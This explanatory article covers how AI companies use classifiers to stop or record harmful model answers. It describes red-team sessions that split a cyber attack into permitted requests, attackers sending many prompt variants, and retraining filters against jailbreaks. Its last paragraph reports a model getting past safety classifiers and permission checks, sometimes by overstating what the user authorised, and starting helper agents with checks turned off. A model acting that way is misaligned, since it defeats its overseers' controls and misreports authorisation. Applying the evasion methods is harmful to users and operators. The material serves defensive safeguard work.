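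An operator can use both kinds of threshold at once. Suppose a service produces a million answers a day, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier has the invented error rates used in the previous section. The service stops answers that score 0.9 or more and records those that score between 0.5 and 0.9.

| Score | Action | Harmful answers | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | Stop | 65 | about 500 |
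| 0.5 to 0.9 | Record | 25 | about 9,500 |
| Below 0.5 | None | 10 | about 990,000 |

The lower threshold finds 25 more harmful answers, but users still received those answers in full. The record is also too long for people to read in full, and only about one entry in 380 is harmful. If a slower automated grader cleared 98% of the harmless entries and kept 80% of the harmful ones, reviewers would have about 210 exchanges to read, 20 of them harmful. Developers can therefore lower the recording threshold only as far as the later review can handle.

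### The best arguments for stopping and for recording

The argument for stopping a flagged answer is that nobody can take back a working procedure once a user has it. Complete logs would let the operator identify the user but not undo the harm, and closing the account would achieve little. This matters most for weapons, where a single success may be enough to cause serious harm.

The case for recording flagged answers is strongest when no single answer warrants blocking. The *System Card* describes how Trajectory Labs, a testing company Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. The classifiers blocked requests that stated the attacker's aim. In ten sessions, the testers instead split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixes for a flaw or explanations of how a type of flaw works. Six of those sessions produced no working attack.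 The other four did, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

Anthropic doesn't regard these as serious failures, because it expects that weaker models would have done about as well without Fable 5.1. But the sessions show the limits of stopping answers one at a time. Each exchange was permitted, so a threshold set for single exchanges didn't catch them. A system that compared requests over time might have detected that they fitted together.

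Some attacks are also easier to spot across many prompts than in a single one. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. One variation may look like a mistake, but hundreds from the same source look like an attack.

Recording also lets an operator test a new classifier before it affects anyone, as Cunningham and colleagues did in their month-long trial on live traffic. An attacker who sees no reaction has no reason to change method, so the operator can watch the method for longer, though this argument is hard to accept when the answers are dangerous.

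Anthropic both stops flagged answers and records them. It thinks that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aims to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Stopping answers is meant to delay attackers while the recorded evidence builds up.

### What Anthropic does in live products

Anthropic's newest account is the help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. Classifiers check every user request and everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its stored memory of earlier conversations. A user can therefore trigger a flag without typing anything suspicious. What happens after a flag depends on the subject and the model.

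| Subject | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | May switch to Opus 4.8 | May switch to Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with possible harmful uses | No switch, and safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 | Switches to Opus 5 |
| Certain work on building advanced language models | No switch | Switches to Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

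The user sees a notice, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation instead. Anthropic also considers signals about how far it can trust an account, so the same request can lead to different results for different users.

The September *System Card* describes a two-stage defence against cyber misuse of Fable 5.1. A linear probe screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then evaluates those exchanges, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block. Because the probe selects by subject, it also passes on a lot of innocent security work, which the language model has to distinguish from attacks.

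Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, many of which it rewrote to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and then added attacks written by automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because it considers them the main route to widespread abuse. Fable 5.1 wrongly blocks less defensive work than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Opus 5 does. Anthropic attributes this to a deliberate "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway. It can widen or narrow this margin by moving the classifier's boundary, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

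In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer switches on biology questions in its own testing. At the June launch, it had said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The 5% figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of traffic flagged in the trial of Constitutional Classifiers++, because a session can contain many requests and the Fable 5 classifiers covered far more subjects.

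### OpenAI, Google and the cloud filters

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage monitor for biology. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns biology, and a reasoning model then determines which kind of biological threat, if any, an answer falls under. OpenAI can block the answer and act against the account. Anthropic's cyber safeguards divide the work in the same way. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a data policy for business customers that The Stack, a trade publication, describes as similar to the storage arrangement Anthropic announced the following month.

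Google's Gemini API reports a blocked prompt and a flagged answer in separate fields, and it returns no text for a flagged answer. Developers can adjust the threshold for several kinds of harm.

The large cloud companies let customers choose between delaying text and risking that users see harmful content. According to the companies' 2025 documentation, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails could either hold each chunk of text until it had passed the checks or send it at once and scan it in the background. In the second mode, a user could see harmful text before the scan finished. Microsoft's Azure service offered a similar asynchronous mode, in which the flag could appear up to about 1,000 characters after the harmful passage. Azure customers could also get approval to have the filter label text without blocking it, which counts as recording here.

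### Does anyone report which layer flagged?

Anthropic's published figures for Fable 5, "fewer than 5% of sessions" and an 85% fall in biology switches, both combine flags on the request with flags during the answer, so they don't show how often the answer itself was flagged. The API's refusal code gives the subject, such as cyber or biology, but not whether the flag was on the request or the answer.

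A business that uses the API could still count second-layer flags itself. When one model takes over from another, the usage record lists how many tokens each wrote. If the first model wrote none, the flag came before the answer began. If it wrote 300, the system had let the prompt through and the flag came while the model was answering, which makes it a second-layer flag. Anthropic's billing rules also depend on whether the flag came before or during the answer, so the company must already record this. Stops in the first few tokens are ambiguous, because the classifier may be reacting late to the prompt.

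### From one flag to a repaired input filter

Once a reviewer has confirmed that a flag came from a real bypass, the operator can use it to repair the input filter. The operator should keep the whole conversation, any documents the model read, the answer up to the point where it was stopped, and each classifier's scores and version. Without the version, nobody can later tell whether an update fixed the problem. If the classifier stopped the answer early, the fragment may not show how much the attacker could have obtained, so the operator may need to let the model finish the answer without showing it to the user.

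In July 2026 Anthropic proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, where each step is several times as serious as the last. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily somebody could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors.

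Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been very serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner can detect the flaw. A reviewer therefore has to judge a flagged answer against what is available at the time.

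One example is too little to train on, so the next step is to generate variants. Peng, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Rapid Response* (2024). They assumed an operator had seen just one example of each attack strategy. They had a language model write many similar attacks, then compared five ways of using these to improve a defence.

Retraining an input filter on generated variants of the example attacks worked best. It cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 on further attacks of the same kind and by more than 15 on attacks that departed from the examples. If 24% of attacks had succeeded before, less than 0.1% of the first group and less than 1.6% of the second would succeed afterward. The results depended heavily on the number of variants and the quality of the model that wrote them.

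The gap between the two factors matters more than either one alone. A filter can learn the features of one generator's variants and miss the same trick in someone else's wording, so the operator should keep some variants out of training, preferably ones from a different generator. In a later experiment with softly worded requests, Karne also found a large gain from retraining.

The operator can add a rule that blocks a particular phrase or format without retraining the filter. A rule is quick to write and easy to remove, but an attacker can often get round it with a small change, so it makes sense as a stopgap until the filter is retrained.

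Before deploying a retrained filter, the operator has to test it on the new attack and its variants, on older attacks that it used to catch, and on ordinary traffic. Retraining on one kind of attack can make a filter worse at catching others, and a filter that learns to block an entire subject will pass the first two tests but wrongly block thousands of harmless users. If retraining raised the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.08%, the filter would wrongly flag 300 more requests per million. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the attack was.

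A good final check is to have the new filter score live traffic without acting on it. After deployment, the operator can run it over stored conversations to find out whether anyone used the attack before the flag.

Anthropic has described one such repair, though it began with a report from Amazon rather than a second-layer flag. The report described a technique that got Fable 5 to do cybersecurity work its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic judged that the technique had only got the model to do routine defensive tasks inside the safety margin, but trained an improved classifier to block it anyway. When the new classifier fires, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 handles the request.

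Anthropic took similar steps in the biology update, this time to remove false alarms. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, created new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research questions. The published account includes the fall in switches but not how many harmful requests the new version misses, so it's unclear whether the narrower classifier provides less protection.

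Changing the input filter isn't always the right fix. If the user asked an innocent question and the model went too far, a stricter filter would only block the next person who asked it. Anthropic also uses flagged outputs to change how it trains its models and to adjust the standing instructions that deployed models receive.

### Stored conversations

Recording and repair both depend on keeping what users wrote, but many businesses pay for a guarantee that the AI company will keep nothing. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that prompts and answers for its most capable models be stored for 30 days, even for customers with these "zero data retention" contracts. By default, its staff can't read the stored conversations, but approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. The system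 deletes the data after 30 days unless an automated flag or a legal duty requires Anthropic to keep it longer.

Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. A bank or law firm may have strict rules about who can see privileged or non-public information. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative that Anthropic announced in September 2026. Customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems look for patterns of misuse and send any flags to the customer's staff, so Anthropic employees don't need to read the conversations. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention.

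Having the customer review flagged answers solves much of the privacy problem, but it could slow repairs. If the customer's staff confirm a new jailbreak and don't report it, the company that trains the input filter can't use it as a training example. The customer may also be the wrong reviewer when the attacker is one of its own employees.

### What a visible stop gives away

An attacker who is refused before the first word learns that the prompt was the problem, while one whose answer stops after three paragraphs learns that the prompt got through and something in the answer triggered the classifier. If the API also returns a code naming the subject, each failed attempt gives the attacker a little more information about what to change.

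Anthropic tests its safeguards with an automated attacker that can make up to 400 calls to the guarded model. The attacker receives feedback when a classifier blocks it, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. This is a much harder test than a fixed list of old jailbreaks. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 on this test.

An operator could show the same message whichever layer stopped the answer, but the timing would still reveal which one it was unless the service held back the whole answer. It could also switch models without telling the user, but honest users would then get weaker answers with no explanation. Anthropic notifies users and has tried to make repeated attempts more expensive. In June 2026 it charged nothing for input when a classifier blocked a request before any output. By September, to disrupt coordinated attacks, it was charging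 for such refusals in biology, advanced language-model development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It chose these subjects because its false positive rates were lowest there, but some users with harmless requests will still pay for a refusal.

The model can also try to get around a stop. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with those in which the model started helper agents with permission checks turned off, made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal.
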